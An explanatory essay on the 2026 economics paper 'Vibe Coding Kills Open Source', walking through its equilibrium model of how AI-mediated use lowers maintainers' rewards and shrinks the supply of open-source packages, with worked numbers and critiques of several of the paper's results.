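# The economic model in "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" (Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann, 2026)

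## How open-source maintainers are rewarded and what AI coding changes

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) is an economics working paper about what happens to open-source software when people build with it through AI agents instead of directly. Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann posted it on arXiv in January 2026, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued it in February as Discussion Paper 21145. AI coding tools lower the cost of building software, but they also reduce the contact with users that rewards many open-source maintainers. In the paper's model, the lost reward outweighs the lower cost if direct contact with users is the maintainers' only source of reward.

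### Packages and maintainers

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may use, change and share for free. Much of it comes as packages, reusable pieces of code that other programs build on. The packages a program needs to run are its dependencies, and these often have dependencies of their own, forming long chains. The *Financial Times* app depends on more than 2,000 packages, according to Sam Learner in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage* (2026). Learner traces one chain of software that the app's readers have probably never heard of: axios, which fetches data, depends on babel, which translates code; babel depends on Node, which runs the language JavaScript outside a web browser; and Node depends on the programming language Python.

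Each package needs a maintainer, a person or team who keeps it working as browsers and devices change and people find security holes in the code. Koren said in an interview on the podcast Practical AI that if everyone stopped contributing to open source today, the existing stock of software would get worse. Sometimes very few people do this work. The core component of curl, a small program that handles requests between machines on the internet, has more than 20 billion installations by its maintainers' estimate. More than 3,000 people have contributed to curl, but its creator, Daniel Stenberg, told Learner that he had long been the only one working on it full time, with volunteers who come and go.

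Most projects are hosted on GitHub, a website that Microsoft owns. Users there report a fault or ask for a feature by opening an "issue". They propose a change to the code through a "pull request", which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or rejects. They can also give a project a star to show public approval. These activities, together with visits to the documentation and questions in public forums, make up engagement, the direct contact that can reward a maintainer, though some of it also takes up the maintainer's free time.

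### Why people give code away

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole (2002) asked why thousands of first-rate programmers would work for free on a public good whose beneficiaries include Fortune 500 companies. They assumed that programmers weigh the present and future benefits and costs of contributing. The main cost is time, which they could have spent on paid work or a degree. But fixing a bug in a tool they need at work helps them do their job better, and an open-source project may be more fun than the job.

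The later rewards are job offers, shares in companies, access to venture capital and the esteem of other programmers. Lerner and Tirole together call these the signaling incentive, because each depends on showing talent to an audience. Theory predicts that this incentive is stronger when the audience can see the work, when effort makes more difference to the result, and when the result is better evidence of talent. Open source fits these conditions well because outsiders can read the code and see who wrote which part. Programmers who want an audience also prefer projects that will attract other programmers, so the same project can succeed or fail depending on whether people expect others to join.

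Lerner and Tirole based this account on four successful projects and warned that the sample was small. The projects do fit the account. Apache, a program that serves web pages, credited on its site even people who had only pointed out a problem, and companies such as IBM hired many Apache contributors. A few months before he applied to the *Financial Times*, Learner released a free tool that traces the downstream paths of rivers, and he credits it with getting him the job. But few contributors do enough to earn much of a reputation. In a count of nearly 13,000 contributors that Lerner and Tirole cite, more than three-quarters had contributed once, and the top tenth had written 72% of the code.

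Companies and maintainers earn money from open-source software in other ways. Red Hat sold technical support and easier-to-install versions of the open-source Linux operating system. Sendmail, Inc. sold more user-friendly interfaces for a free email program and employed two engineers who worked almost full time on the free version. Individual maintainers can sell consulting or an add-on, collect donations, or maintain the software as part of a paid job. In a 2024 survey by the software company Tidelift, which Help Net Security reported in *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*, 60% of maintainers called themselves unpaid hobbyists, and most of those said they would like some pay. A quarter received income from donation programmes, and 24% maintained their packages as an explicit part of a salaried job.

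These incentives depend to different degrees on users visiting the project. Paid add-ons depend heavily on visits, because buyers tend to find them on the same pages as the documentation. Consulting is similar, because the client is often a user who got stuck. Small donations come from people who have seen the request. Reputation requires that people know the package and who is behind it, though a high download count on a CV might partly make up for a lack of this recognition. A large corporate sponsorship or a foundation grant needs only a few people to decide that the package matters. Salaried maintenance hardly depends on visits, since a company that needs a package for its own products benefits from the upkeep whether or not other people read the documentation. The same is true of a programmer who fixes a bug for private use.

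### What open source is worth

Users receive far more from open source than they pay for. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper sponsored by the Linux Foundation, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the labour cost of rewriting widely used packages from scratch. They counted the lines of code and applied a standard model of programming effort, which gave a cost of $4.15 billion to rewrite each package once. They then multiplied each package's cost by the estimated number of firms using it. The total, $8.8 trillion, is what firms would spend if open source did not exist and each had to write its own copy of everything it uses. According to the technology news site The Stack, the researchers consider this an underestimate because their data leave out operating systems.

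The $8.8 trillion measures duplicated work that firms avoid, not income or a market price. Chad Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objected that if a free package vanished, firms would never each rebuild it, because one company would do so and sell it to the rest. Hoffmann and colleagues worked through that alternative in an appendix and got $177 million. The objection is a good reason not to treat the $8.8 trillion as a price.

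Koren nonetheless draws on this research. On Practical AI, he cited at least a thousandfold gap between the value of open source and the work that goes into it, and concluded that open source can survive only with a very large user base because each user brings in so little. That conclusion requires only the weaker claim that maintainers collect a small part of what users gain, which is hard to dispute when the software is free.

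### Two meanings of vibe coding

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described telling a language model what he wanted, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in until they went away. He aimed to "forget that the code even exists", and thought this approach was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. Martin Fowler uses the term in the same sense in *Vibe Coding* (2026). He notes that many people now also apply it to programmers who let AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, which he would rather call agentic programming.

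Koren and colleagues define vibe coding as building software through an AI agent that selects and assembles packages for the user, often without the user reading documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise engaging with maintainers. Unlike Karpathy's definition, theirs does not depend on whether anyone reads the code. An engineer who checks every line an agent writes, but never visits the projects whose packages it installed, is vibe coding by their definition but not by his. A plainer name for what they describe is AI-mediated use, as opposed to direct use, in which the user deals with the project directly.

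Suppose a developer has to add a booking calendar to a company's website.

| Step | Direct use | Through an AI agent | What the maintainer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a package | Compares several project pages and picks one | The agent picks one | A visitor who learns the package's name and who makes it |
| Installing it | Downloads it from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages | The agent downloads it from npm | Nothing: the download count rises either way |
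| Learning to use it | Reads the documentation, and passes the notice for the paid version | The agent knows the documentation from training, or fetches it | A reader who might buy, donate or hire |
| Getting stuck | Asks in a public forum or on the project's GitHub page | Asks the agent in a private chat | A public question, with an answer that others could find |
| Hitting a bug | Opens an issue, perhaps with a fix | The agent works around it | A bug report, and perhaps a future contributor |
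| Finishing | Stars the project or recommends it to a colleague | Moves on, perhaps without knowing the package's name | Public credit |

In the right-hand column, only the download remains. This is an extreme case, since a developer can still tell the agent which package to use and read its documentation, and agents can open issues too. How far real use has moved in this direction is an empirical question. Koren points to Tailwind, a web-design package whose use rose while visits to its website fell, and Learner points to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where new questions have nearly stopped.

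### The question and the borrowed tools

Koren dates the idea to November or December 2025, when his social-media feeds filled with vibe-coded apps that people wanted others to download. He wondered why he would bother when he could make his own version in half an hour. He and his co-authors were already studying the software industry, and they turned to the supply side, asking whether developers will keep building and releasing packages if many users reach them only through AI.

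Koren, Békés, Hinz and Lohmann built a model because there was little data at the time. Koren also prefers a model because even a large survey of developers may miss how users and developers react to one another. If maintainers gain less from each user, fewer of them release packages. New software then costs more to make because there are fewer packages to build on, and this discourages other developers. In an equilibrium model, these reactions continue until nobody has a reason to change what they do.

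All four authors started out as specialists in international trade. Koren told Learner that they began with fairly standard trade models, in which firms make products of differing quality and compete for a market. One precursor is Paul Krugman's work of 1979 and 1980, which models each firm as making its own variety of a product and having to cover a fixed cost, so a larger market can support more varieties. Because buyers value variety, countries can gain from trade even when they are much alike.

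In 2003, Marc Melitz added differences between firms. Each firm pays to enter before it knows how productive it will be, and only those productive enough can cover their further fixed costs. Trade pushes out the least productive firms and lets the most productive grow, which raises average productivity. In *Gains from Trade when Firms Matter* (2012), Melitz and Daniel Trefler count both the love of variety and this shift of labour and capital towards more productive firms among the main gains from trade.

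In the software version, a package replaces a product variety, and the package's quality replaces a firm's productivity. A developer bears a cost to build the package before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether releasing and maintaining it is worth a further cost. Unlike buyers in the trade models, users pay nothing, so a maintainer's revenue is the number of users multiplied by what each is worth to the maintainer in money, reputation or career prospects. The whole argument depends on this definition of revenue. A package can gain users through AI and still bring its maintainer less revenue if those new users are worth little.

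### Three expectations

Koren and colleagues expect lost rewards to shrink the supply of open-source software, leaving users worse off even though programming has become more productive. Describing the maintainer's side to Learner, Koren asked why someone who wants to be popular among humans would write something that only machines use.

The opposing argument is that the benefit of easier programming outweighs the loss, and Koren agrees that AI makes programming easier. He said on the Practical AI podcast that before AI, a developer might have judged an idea not good enough to justify choosing a licence, writing documentation and answering users. AI reduces much of that work, which by itself would probably lead developers to release more open-source packages. A maintainer who gains less from each user may carry on if the work also takes much less time. The disagreement is therefore about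 how much work AI saves and how much of maintainers' reward depended on direct contact with users in the first place. Perhaps little of it did for maintainers whose employers pay them to do the work.

Many maintainers complain instead about too much contact of the wrong kind. In January 2026 Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying for reports of security flaws, blaming a flood of worthless AI-generated submissions. The same month Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, announced that he would close the project to all outside contributions. For those who see workload as the greater threat, the danger is that AI has made a plausible-looking report or pull request very easy to produce, while a person still has to read it. Earning more money per user would not by itself reduce the number of submissions maintainers have to read.

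## How the model works before AI enters

The baseline model has no AI. Every user deals with packages directly, and each user is worth the same to a maintainer. Koren and colleagues start with the users, because a developer's decisions to build and release a package depend on how many users it would attract.

The worked numbers below are calculated from the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper itself. Unless another value is given, they use the paper's preferred values of σ = 1.5, γ = 3 and β = 1/3.

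### How users choose

Each user picks one package. The benefit a user gets from it is

benefit = ν × q × u

Here q is the package's quality, which is the same for everyone. The productivity multiplier u applies to all packages alike, and it stays fixed until AI enters. The remaining term, ν, is a random number for how well this package happens to fit this user. Users take whichever package gives them the largest benefit, so a mediocre package still attracts the people whom it happens to suit. With the distribution that the paper assumes for ν, a package's share of users is

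share = q^σ / (m_s × q̄^σ)

The denominator is the sum of q^σ over all shared packages, where m_s is the number of these packages and q̄ is their average quality, computed from q^σ. The multiplier u drops out because it affects all packages equally.

Suppose there are only two packages, with qualities 1 and 2. With σ at 1.5, the better package gets 2^1.5/(1 + 2^1.5) of the users, or about 74%, and the other gets 26%. If σ were 3, the split would be 89% to 11%. The higher σ is, the more readily users switch to a better package.

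User welfare, the benefit a user can expect from the best available choice, is

U = q̄ × u × m_s^(1/σ)

Variety raises welfare because a user with more packages to choose from is more likely to find a good fit. Doubling the number of packages without changing their average quality raises welfare by 59% when σ is 1.5, but by only 26% when σ is 3, because packages are then closer substitutes.

Real programs combine many packages, as the *Financial Times* app does. Koren and his co-authors describe a typical user as a programmer who builds a script or an internal tool from existing packages. Their model simplifies that work to a single choice. It also fixes the number of users, setting it to one. This simplification matters more, because it means a new package can gain users only by taking them from other packages.

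### Which packages developers release

A package's quality, which its developer learns only after building it, comes from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are low and a few are very high:

chance that quality exceeds x = x^(−γ), for x of 1 or more

With γ = 3, one package in eight has a quality above 2, and one in a thousand has a quality above 10. If γ were 2, one in a hundred would exceed 10.

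A maintainer's total reward is the reward per user, π, times the package's share of users. The number of users is set to one, so π is also the total reward available to all maintainers together.

Releasing a package costs τ, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. A developer releases it if

π × q^σ / (m_s × q̄^σ) ≥ τ

Better packages attract more users, so releasing a package is profitable only above a quality cutoff, q0. A package at the cutoff earns τ, just enough to cover its cost. A package of quality q earns τ × (q/q0)^σ, so with σ = 1.5, a package of twice the cutoff quality earns about 2.83τ.

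The number of shared packages follows from comparing the average package with the one at the cutoff. Under the Pareto distribution, the average shared package has γ/(γ − σ) times as many users as the package at the cutoff, wherever the cutoff lies. The paper writes this ratio as Λ^σ. It equals 2 at the preferred values, and it is finite only if γ is greater than σ, which the paper assumes. The average shared package therefore earns 2τ. All shared packages together earn π, so there must be π/(2τ) of them. In general,

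m_s = π / (τ × Λ^σ)

For example, suppose the total reward is 1,000 and sharing a package costs 5. Then developers share 100 packages, which earn 10 on average, and the worst one earns 5.

The number of packages developed, m, does not appear in this formula. Suppose developers build 1,000 packages and share the best tenth, which puts the cutoff at a quality of 2.15. Now suppose they build 2,000. If the cutoff stayed at 2.15, 200 packages would compete for the same users, and the weakest would earn 2.50, half of what it costs to release. Developers would hold back the weaker packages until the cutoff had risen to 2.71. At that level one package in twenty passes, which again makes 100. The paper's formula for the cutoff is

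q0 = (τ × m × Λ^σ / π)^(1/γ)

Doubling development thus raises average quality by 26% and leaves the number of shared packages unchanged. The number stays exactly the same only because quality follows a Pareto distribution, which keeps the ratio of average quality to cutoff quality constant as the cutoff moves. With another distribution, the number of shared packages could rise or fall somewhat as developers built more.

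### How many packages developers build

A developer considering a new package compares its development cost, Φ, with the net reward they expect before they know its quality. In the example, maintainers earn 1,000 in total and spend 500 on sharing, which leaves an average of 0.50 for each of the 1,000 packages. If a package costs 0.50 to build, developers do equally well by entering or staying out. With 2,000 packages, the expected net reward would be 0.25, which is less than the development cost, so fewer developers would enter.

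The paper calls this condition free entry and writes it as

Φ = [σ/(γ − σ)] × π / (m × Λ^σ)

Substituting the definition of Λ^σ gives a simpler version:

m × Φ = (σ/γ) × π

Developers spend a fixed fraction of the total reward on development. At the preferred values this fraction is one half, and they spend the other half on sharing (m_s × τ). As a group they therefore spend everything they earn, but individual results vary widely. In the example, nine developers in ten lose what they spent on building, and the top 1% of shared packages have 10% of the users.

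The simpler version also shows that, for a given development cost, more extreme successes (a lower γ) raise entry. At γ = 2, developers would spend three-quarters of the total reward on building packages. Koren and colleagues say that a lower γ discourages entry because the best packages take more of the market, but γ appears twice in their equation, and the net effect is the opposite.

### How software makes new software cheaper

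So far Φ has been a given number. In the full model it depends on the cost of labour, κ, and on how useful existing software is:

Φ = κ^(1−β) × U^(−β)

U measures both user welfare and the usefulness of existing software to developers, because developers use packages too. The software share, β, is the weight of existing software in making new software. With β = 1/3, doubling the cost of labour raises the development cost by 59%, while doubling the usefulness of existing software lowers it by 21%. Software can replace some human work but never all of it because, according to the paper, people still design the software, make the product decisions and oversee the work.

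This equation creates the feedback that the paper calls "software-begets-software". Suppose cheaper labour lowers the development cost by 1%. Free entry then raises the number of packages by about 1%. The number of shared packages does not change, but their average quality rises by a third of 1%. Better software lowers the development cost by a further ninth of 1%, which brings in a ninth of 1% more packages, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + … is 9/8, so the feedback makes the original effect one-eighth larger. With β at 2/3, an upper bound that the paper also considers, the feedback would make it 29% larger.

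Each round is smaller than the one before, so the process settles. Combining the cost equation with free entry gives, apart from a constant,

m^(1−β/γ) = κ^(β−1) × u^β × π^(1+β/σ−β/γ) × τ^(β/γ−β/σ)

The left side rises steadily with m, and the right side does not contain m, so only one value of m can satisfy the equation. This is the core of Proposition 1, which states that a unique equilibrium exists whenever γ is greater than σ.

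At the preferred values, the proposition's formulas apply only if releasing and maintaining a package costs at least as much as building it. The formulas imply that developers share a fraction Φ/τ of the packages they build. This fraction cannot exceed 1, because the lowest possible quality is 1 and the cutoff cannot be below that. The condition may well hold, since τ includes upkeep. If building cost more, developers would share everything they made, and additional development would add to the number of shared packages.

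### What raises and lowers entry

Corollary 1 gives the elasticities of entry, which are the percentage changes in the number of packages developed when one parameter rises by 1%. The same equations give the effects on shared packages, quality and welfare.

| A 1% rise in | Packages developed (m) | Shared packages (m_s) | Average quality (q̄) | User welfare (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user (π) | +1.25% | +1% | +0.08% | +0.75% |
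| Productivity multiplier (u) | +0.375% | 0 | +0.125% | +1.125% |
| Labour cost (κ) | −0.75% | 0 | −0.25% | −0.25% |
| Sharing cost (τ) | −0.125% | −1% | +0.29% | −0.375% |

A 1% higher reward raises entry by 1.25%, compared with 1% if software were not an input to software. The increase is larger because a higher reward also increases the number of shared packages, which makes development cheaper, and the feedback then enlarges both effects.

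Productivity has a weaker effect on entry because it acts only through the development cost, in which existing software has a weight of only a third. To offset a 1% fall in π, u must rise by about 3.3%. This ratio matters once AI changes both.

The paper contradicts itself on how the sharing cost, τ, affects entry. Equation (9) gives an elasticity of −0.125, so entry falls as τ rises. The text below the equation says that entry rises with τ because the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety.

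A higher τ helps packages that are good enough to be released anyway, because they face fewer competitors, but it also makes release less likely to be profitable. For a developer who doesn't yet know a package's quality, these two effects cancel out. The remaining effect is on the development cost. With m unchanged, a 1% rise in τ raises average quality by a third of 1%, but the loss of variety lowers welfare by two-thirds of 1%. Existing software becomes less useful on balance, which raises the development cost, so fewer developers enter.

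Corollary 2 contains a related slip. It states that any parameter change that raises entry also raises average quality and user welfare. This is true of welfare for all four parameters in the table, but it is not true of quality for τ. If releasing a package becomes cheaper, entry and welfare rise, but average quality falls because developers now release weaker packages.

### Does the market supply enough packages?

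A developer who builds a good package helps its users and makes later software cheaper to build, but the developer's reward may not reflect all of these benefits. By Theorem 1, the market therefore develops too few packages whenever π is less than q̄ × u, the quality of the average package multiplied by its productivity.

The theorem compares the market with an imaginary planner who chooses m to maximize user welfare minus total development cost. The proof in the appendix relies on monotonicity, meaning that entry rises whenever π rises. Koren and colleagues argue that entry must be below the planner's level because developers receive less than the value they create. But monotonicity shows only that a higher reward would bring more entry. It does not show where the planner's optimum is, and that optimum also changes with π, because π determines how many packages developers share.

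Solving the planner's problem directly fills the gap. As m grows, user welfare rises in proportion to m^(1/γ), and total development cost rises in proportion to m^(1−β/γ). The planner stops where one more package would add as much to cost as to welfare, which gives

m × Φ = U / (γ − β)

At the preferred values, the planner would spend 37.5% of user welfare on development. The market spends (σ/γ) × π, or half the total reward. The market therefore develops too few packages if

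π < γ × U / [σ × (γ − β)]

which comes to π < 0.75 × U, with U taken at the market's level of entry.

This differs from the paper's condition because U also includes variety. The correct condition is π < 0.75 × q̄ × u × m_s^(2/3). With 100 shared packages, the market would still develop too few even if π were as high as 16 times q̄ × u, so the paper's condition is much stricter than necessary. It is too weak only when there are fewer than about 1.5 shared packages. For example, if m_s were 1 and π were 90% of q̄ × u, the market would develop 39% more packages than the planner, although the theorem says it would develop too few. If m_s counts actual packages, this exception hardly matters, and a better proof supports the theorem's conclusion.

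This result is different from a shortage of shared packages, although the paper calls the two equivalent. In the planner's problem as the paper defines it, m_s does not depend on m, so the extra development would raise quality but leave the number of shared packages the same. A planner who could also lower the quality cutoff would have reason to do so under the same condition, π < 0.75 × U, because lowering it slightly from the market outcome would raise welfare by more than the extra sharing cost.

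Koren and his co-authors estimate that development costs are about 0.1% of what users gain. Taken literally, the planner's condition would then require about 43,000 times as many packages. That number is not a credible estimate of the shortage, because the model keeps the cost of labour constant however many developers are needed and lets quality rise without limit. The conclusion that too few packages are built is more secure, since the planner would want about 11 times as many even if development costs were 10% of users' gains.

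The paper gives GitHub Sponsors, through which people donate to maintainers, as an example of a higher π, and foundation grants for infrastructure as an example of a lower Φ. Both would increase entry. In the baseline, a grant that makes development cheaper improves the quality of the shared packages without adding to their number. A higher reward per user increases both quality and number, but it increases number far more.

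### What maintainers cannot choose

Developers in the model decide whether to build a package and whether to release it, but not how hard to work on it. They cannot spend longer on a package to make it better, answer fewer questions when they are tired, or let it decay gradually. Packages in the model also differ only in quality, although the paper notes that some real packages are infrastructure that many programs depend on and few people see.

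Maintainers' effort enters the model only through the labour that goes into Φ and the fixed sharing cost τ. When building a package, developers choose the cheapest mix of labour and existing software, but more labour does not make high quality more likely. After release, every package costs the same τ to maintain however many people use it, so a program as widely installed as curl takes no more upkeep than one that just passes the cutoff.

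If the reward per user falls, a maintainer in the model either maintains the package exactly as before or does not release it. Real maintainers can also do less work, for instance by fixing only the serious bugs. In the model, maintainers gain from contact with users and spend no time on it. The baseline can represent a flood of worthless bug reports only as a higher τ for every package. A 10% rise in τ would reduce the number of shared packages by 9% and user welfare by 3.5%. Average quality would rise by nearly 3%, because developers would no longer release the weakest packages.

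## The paper's argument that AI-mediated use shrinks the supply of projects

In the model, AI raises the productivity multiplier u by making packages more useful, and lowers the reward per user π by reducing direct contact with users. Koren and colleagues argue that once ordinary users, and not only developers, work through AI agents, the lower reward has by far the larger effect on how many packages developers build.

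The number of users, the cost of labour and the cost of sharing a package all stay the same. The worked numbers again use the paper's preferred values, now with θ = 3. Most of these numbers are calculated from the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper.

### How users choose between direct use and AI

A user who has picked a package now also decides whether to use it directly or through an AI agent. Direct use of a package of quality q has a usefulness of q, and AI-mediated use has a usefulness of ζ × q. The number ζ (zeta) is therefore AI's usefulness relative to direct use. It is 0 if AI is unavailable, 1 if both ways work equally well on average, and above 1 if AI works better. Users also differ at random in how well each way suits them, so some still read the documentation when most people have stopped. The share of users who go through AI is

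v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

Here θ, mode substitutability, measures how readily users switch between direct and AI-mediated use of the same package. The package's quality cancels out, so v is the same for a famous package and an obscure one.

Plotted against ζ, this share follows an S-shaped curve. With θ = 3, only 11% of users go through AI when it is half as useful as direct use (ζ = 0.5). The share is 30% at ζ = 0.75, 50% at ζ = 1 and 70% at ζ = 1.33, then rises more slowly to 89% at ζ = 2. A higher θ makes the middle of the curve steeper. With θ = 6, the share would rise from 15% at ζ = 0.75 to 85% at ζ = 1.33. A modest improvement in AI can therefore change how most people use software, if it comes when AI is about as useful as direct use.

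Having a second way to use each package also raises the benefit that users can expect from it. The multiplier is

u = (1 + ζ^θ)^(1/θ) = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

The two forms are equal because 1 − v is 1/(1 + ζ^θ). Without AI, v is 0 and u is 1. When AI is as useful as direct use, u is 1.26, because each user can choose whichever suits them better. At v = 0.7, u is 1.49.

The second form can be used to infer the gain from AI from the share of people who use it. Trade economists use a similar formula to infer a country's gain from imports from how much it imports. For a given share of AI users, the gain is smaller when θ is higher. If the two ways are close substitutes, a small advantage is enough to make most people switch, so widespread switching is not evidence of a large benefit. With θ = 10, for example, a 70% share would imply a gain of only 13%.

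### If only developers use AI

Theorem 2 describes what the paper calls the short run. Developers build their packages with AI, but final users still deal with projects directly, so the reward per user does not change. AI's only direct effect in this case is to lower the cost of development.

In the baseline model, entry has an elasticity of 0.375 with respect to u. If developers use AI at the level v = 0.7, entry rises by a factor of 1.49^0.375, or 16%. The number of shared packages does not change, because it depends only on the total reward and the cost of sharing. In the earlier example, where the total reward was 1,000 and sharing cost 5, developers built 1,000 packages and released the best 100. They now build 1,162 and still release 100. The quality cutoff rises from 2.15 to 2.27, and average quality rises by 5%.

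User welfare also rises by 5%. The gain is small because users benefit only from the better selection of packages and cannot yet use AI themselves.

All the additional packages remain unreleased. Koren and colleagues connect this result with complaints about "AI slop", and cite curl's maintainer, who said that a fifth of the security reports he received in 2025 were AI-generated slop. The model fits a growing stock of code that nobody except its creator uses. But it does not explain false security reports, because these take up the time of people who maintain released packages, and an unreleased package in the model takes up nobody else's time.

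Theorem 2 also relies on a sharp division between developers and users. Developers in the model can use AI to build on other packages without reducing anyone's reward, because only final users provide the reward. In practice, many people who read a package's documentation are developers building something else. If they adopt AI first, maintainers start losing contact with them immediately. The theorem is more useful as an account of what AI would do if rewards did not fall than as a prediction of the first few years.

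### When users switch as well

Koren and colleagues do not expect rewards to hold up. Their Assumption 3, which they call the traditional business model, is

π = π₀ × (1 − v)

where π₀ is the reward per user before AI. A direct user is worth as much to the maintainer as before, and a user who goes through AI is worth nothing. If 70% of users go through AI, the average reward falls by 70%.

Koren said on Practical AI that whatever developers care about is roughly proportional to the human attention they get, and he regards attention as a fixed resource. A programmer who is busy instructing an agent and checking its work has less attention left for the people who wrote the packages.

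Theorem 3 combines the lower reward with the higher productivity. Entry has an elasticity of 1.25 with respect to π and 0.375 with respect to u, so

m/m₀ = (1 − v)^1.25 × [(1 − v)^(−1/3)]^0.375 = (1 − v)^1.125

The subscript 0 marks values before AI. The number of shared packages is proportional to π, so it is multiplied by 1 − v. Average quality varies with (m/π)^(1/3), where m/π is the number of packages developers build per unit of reward. The exponent of 1 − v in average quality is therefore (1.125 − 1)/3, or 1/24.

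User welfare is q̄ × u × m_s^(2/3), so its exponent comes from adding those of quality, productivity and variety:

1/24 − 1/3 + 2/3 = 3/8

The table gives the general exponents and the results at three levels of AI use. D is 1/σ − 1/θ, which equals 1/3 at the preferred values.

| | Exponent of (1 − v) | At preferred values | v = 0.5 | v = 0.7 | v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages developed (m) | 1 + βγD/(γ − β) | 1.125 | −54% | −74% | −93% |
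| Shared packages (m_s) | 1 | 1 | −50% | −70% | −90% |
| Average quality (q̄) | βD/(γ − β) | 0.042 | −3% | −5% | −9% |
| User welfare (U) | γD/(γ − β) | 0.375 | −23% | −36% | −58% |

In the example, AI-mediated use by 70% of users reduces the total reward from 1,000 to 300. Developers build 258 packages instead of 1,000 and release 30 instead of 100.

Users would be 49% better off if they gained AI and the supply of packages stayed the same. But the loss of variety reduces their welfare by 55%, and the lower average quality reduces it by a further 5%. Together, the three effects leave welfare at about 64% of its original level (1.49 × 0.45 × 0.95).

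Since all four exponents are positive, every improvement in AI makes users worse off in the long run. If AI-mediated use were ten times as useful as direct use, 99.9% of users would choose it, and their welfare would be more than 90% lower than without AI. Koren and colleagues accept this implication, writing that collapse is "inevitable" under the traditional business model as adoption becomes nearly universal.

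The algebra is correct, but the result is hard to take literally for very capable AI, because users in the model always need a package that a human developer chose to build and release. They cannot ask an agent to write the code from scratch, however good AI becomes. Koren speculated on the Practical AI podcast that agents might eventually need only a few core libraries, which people would have to maintain very well. The model is more informative about a period in which agents still rely heavily on existing packages.

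### Why the lost reward has the larger effect

At v = 0.7, the loss of reward alone would reduce entry by 78%, while the gain in productivity alone would raise it by 16%. Together, the two effects reduce it by 74%.

The effects differ so much partly because productivity acts only through the development cost, as in the baseline. A 49% increase in productivity (u = 1.49) lowers the development cost of a package by about 12% if the supply of other packages stays the same. Offsetting a 70% loss of reward would require u to rise to about 55.

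A programmer who finds AI only slightly more convenient than reading the documentation gains a little by switching, but the maintainer loses all the reward that came from this user. The programmer has no reason to take that loss into account, and one person's decision hardly changes which packages exist. When most users switch, however, they all end up with fewer packages.

The long-run fall in welfare comes from users who switch to AI without bearing the cost to maintainers. In their introduction, Koren and colleagues instead attribute it to business stealing, in which a new package draws users away from existing ones and its developer ignores the other maintainers' loss. Business stealing occurs in the model, but alone it leads to too many packages, since a developer can earn a reward by attracting users whom another package already served.

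The introduction also emphasizes that the feedback between existing and new software now works in reverse. At the preferred values, this feedback adds little to the decline, nearly all of which comes from the assumption that AI-mediated users are worth nothing to maintainers. If software were not an input to software (β = 0), entry would fall by 70% instead of 74%, and welfare by 33% instead of 36%. Even at the paper's upper bound of β = 2/3, the falls would be 79% and 40%.

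### Do maintainers put in less effort?

Maintainers as a group do less work, but no individual maintainer in the model does less work on a package, because developers cannot choose their effort. Together they still spend everything they earn, so when the total reward falls by 70%, the total resources going into open source also fall by 70%.

In the example, building a single package costs 16% more in the long run than it did before AI, up from 0.50 to 0.58. AI alone would have made it about 12% cheaper, but the smaller variety of packages raises the cost by 31% and their lower average quality adds another 2%. Since labour accounts for a constant two-thirds of the cost, the human work in each package also rises by 16%.

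The maintainers who remain earn about 8% more from a package of a given quality than before AI. Such a package has 3.6 times as many users, because the same number of people now choose among far fewer packages. Only 30% of these users deal with the project directly, but they still outnumber the direct users it had before, and the maintainer's reward grows in proportion. Developers as a group break even both before and after the change, so the long-run loss in the model falls on users.

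This outcome depends on the number of users being fixed and on developers adjusting fully. For an existing maintainer whose visits fall by 70%, nothing offsets the loss until enough competing projects have disappeared. If real maintainers carry on but do less work, which the model does not allow, a count of released packages would understate the decline.

### The quality cutoff falls in the long run

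In the model, average quality is a fixed multiple of the quality threshold for sharing, so the two must rise or fall together. Koren and colleagues contradict this in their introduction, where they write that, in the long-run equilibrium, AI-mediated use raises the threshold while average quality falls. Under the paper's equations, both fall by about 5% at v = 0.7.

The threshold does rise if the reward falls before developers can respond by building fewer packages. Suppose they have already built the 1,000 packages in the example when the total reward drops to 300. Only 30 can then cover their sharing costs, so maintainers withdraw the weaker 70. The threshold rises from 2.15 to 3.22, and average quality rises by 49%. Over time, the lower reward discourages new development, and the 30 released packages come from 258 candidates instead of 1,000. With fewer candidates, the threshold falls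 to 2.05, slightly below its original level.

The model compares only the starting point and the end point, but the period in between matters for testing it. Shortly after AI adoption, the average quality of maintained packages could rise because the weaker ones disappear first. This would be consistent with the paper's mechanism, even though its long-run prediction is lower quality.

The proportion of packages that developers release also changes direction, falling from 10% to 8.6% when only developers use AI but rising to 11.6% when users switch too. In the long run developers release fewer packages because they build far fewer, even though they release a slightly larger fraction of what they build.

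### Why mode substitutability matters

Theorem 3 also relies on Assumption 2, which states that θ is greater than σ. This means that users switch more readily between direct and AI-mediated use of one package than between packages. Koren and colleagues consider this plausible because both ways of using a package give access to the same functions, while another package may do something different.

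The assumption determines whether users lose more from reduced variety than they gain from AI. Before feedback, the loss of variety multiplies welfare by (1 − v)^(1/σ), and AI multiplies it by (1 − v)^(−1/θ). Variety is more valuable when packages are poor substitutes for one another (low σ), and AI is more valuable when direct use is a poor substitute for it (low θ). The loss therefore exceeds the gain whenever θ is above σ. Feedback enlarges the net effect by about an eighth but cannot change its direction.

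The next table varies θ while keeping σ at 1.5 and the AI-mediated share at 70%. The paper uses θ values of 3 and 4 in its calculations. The table includes the two lower values to show what happens when Assumption 2 fails.

| θ | AI's relative usefulness (ζ) | Productivity multiplier (u) | Packages developed | Shared packages | Average quality | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.35 | −75% | −70% | −6% | −43% |
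| 3 | 1.33 | 1.49 | −74% | −70% | −5% | −36% |
| 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.23 | −70% | −70% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.73 | −68% | −70% | +3% | +25% |

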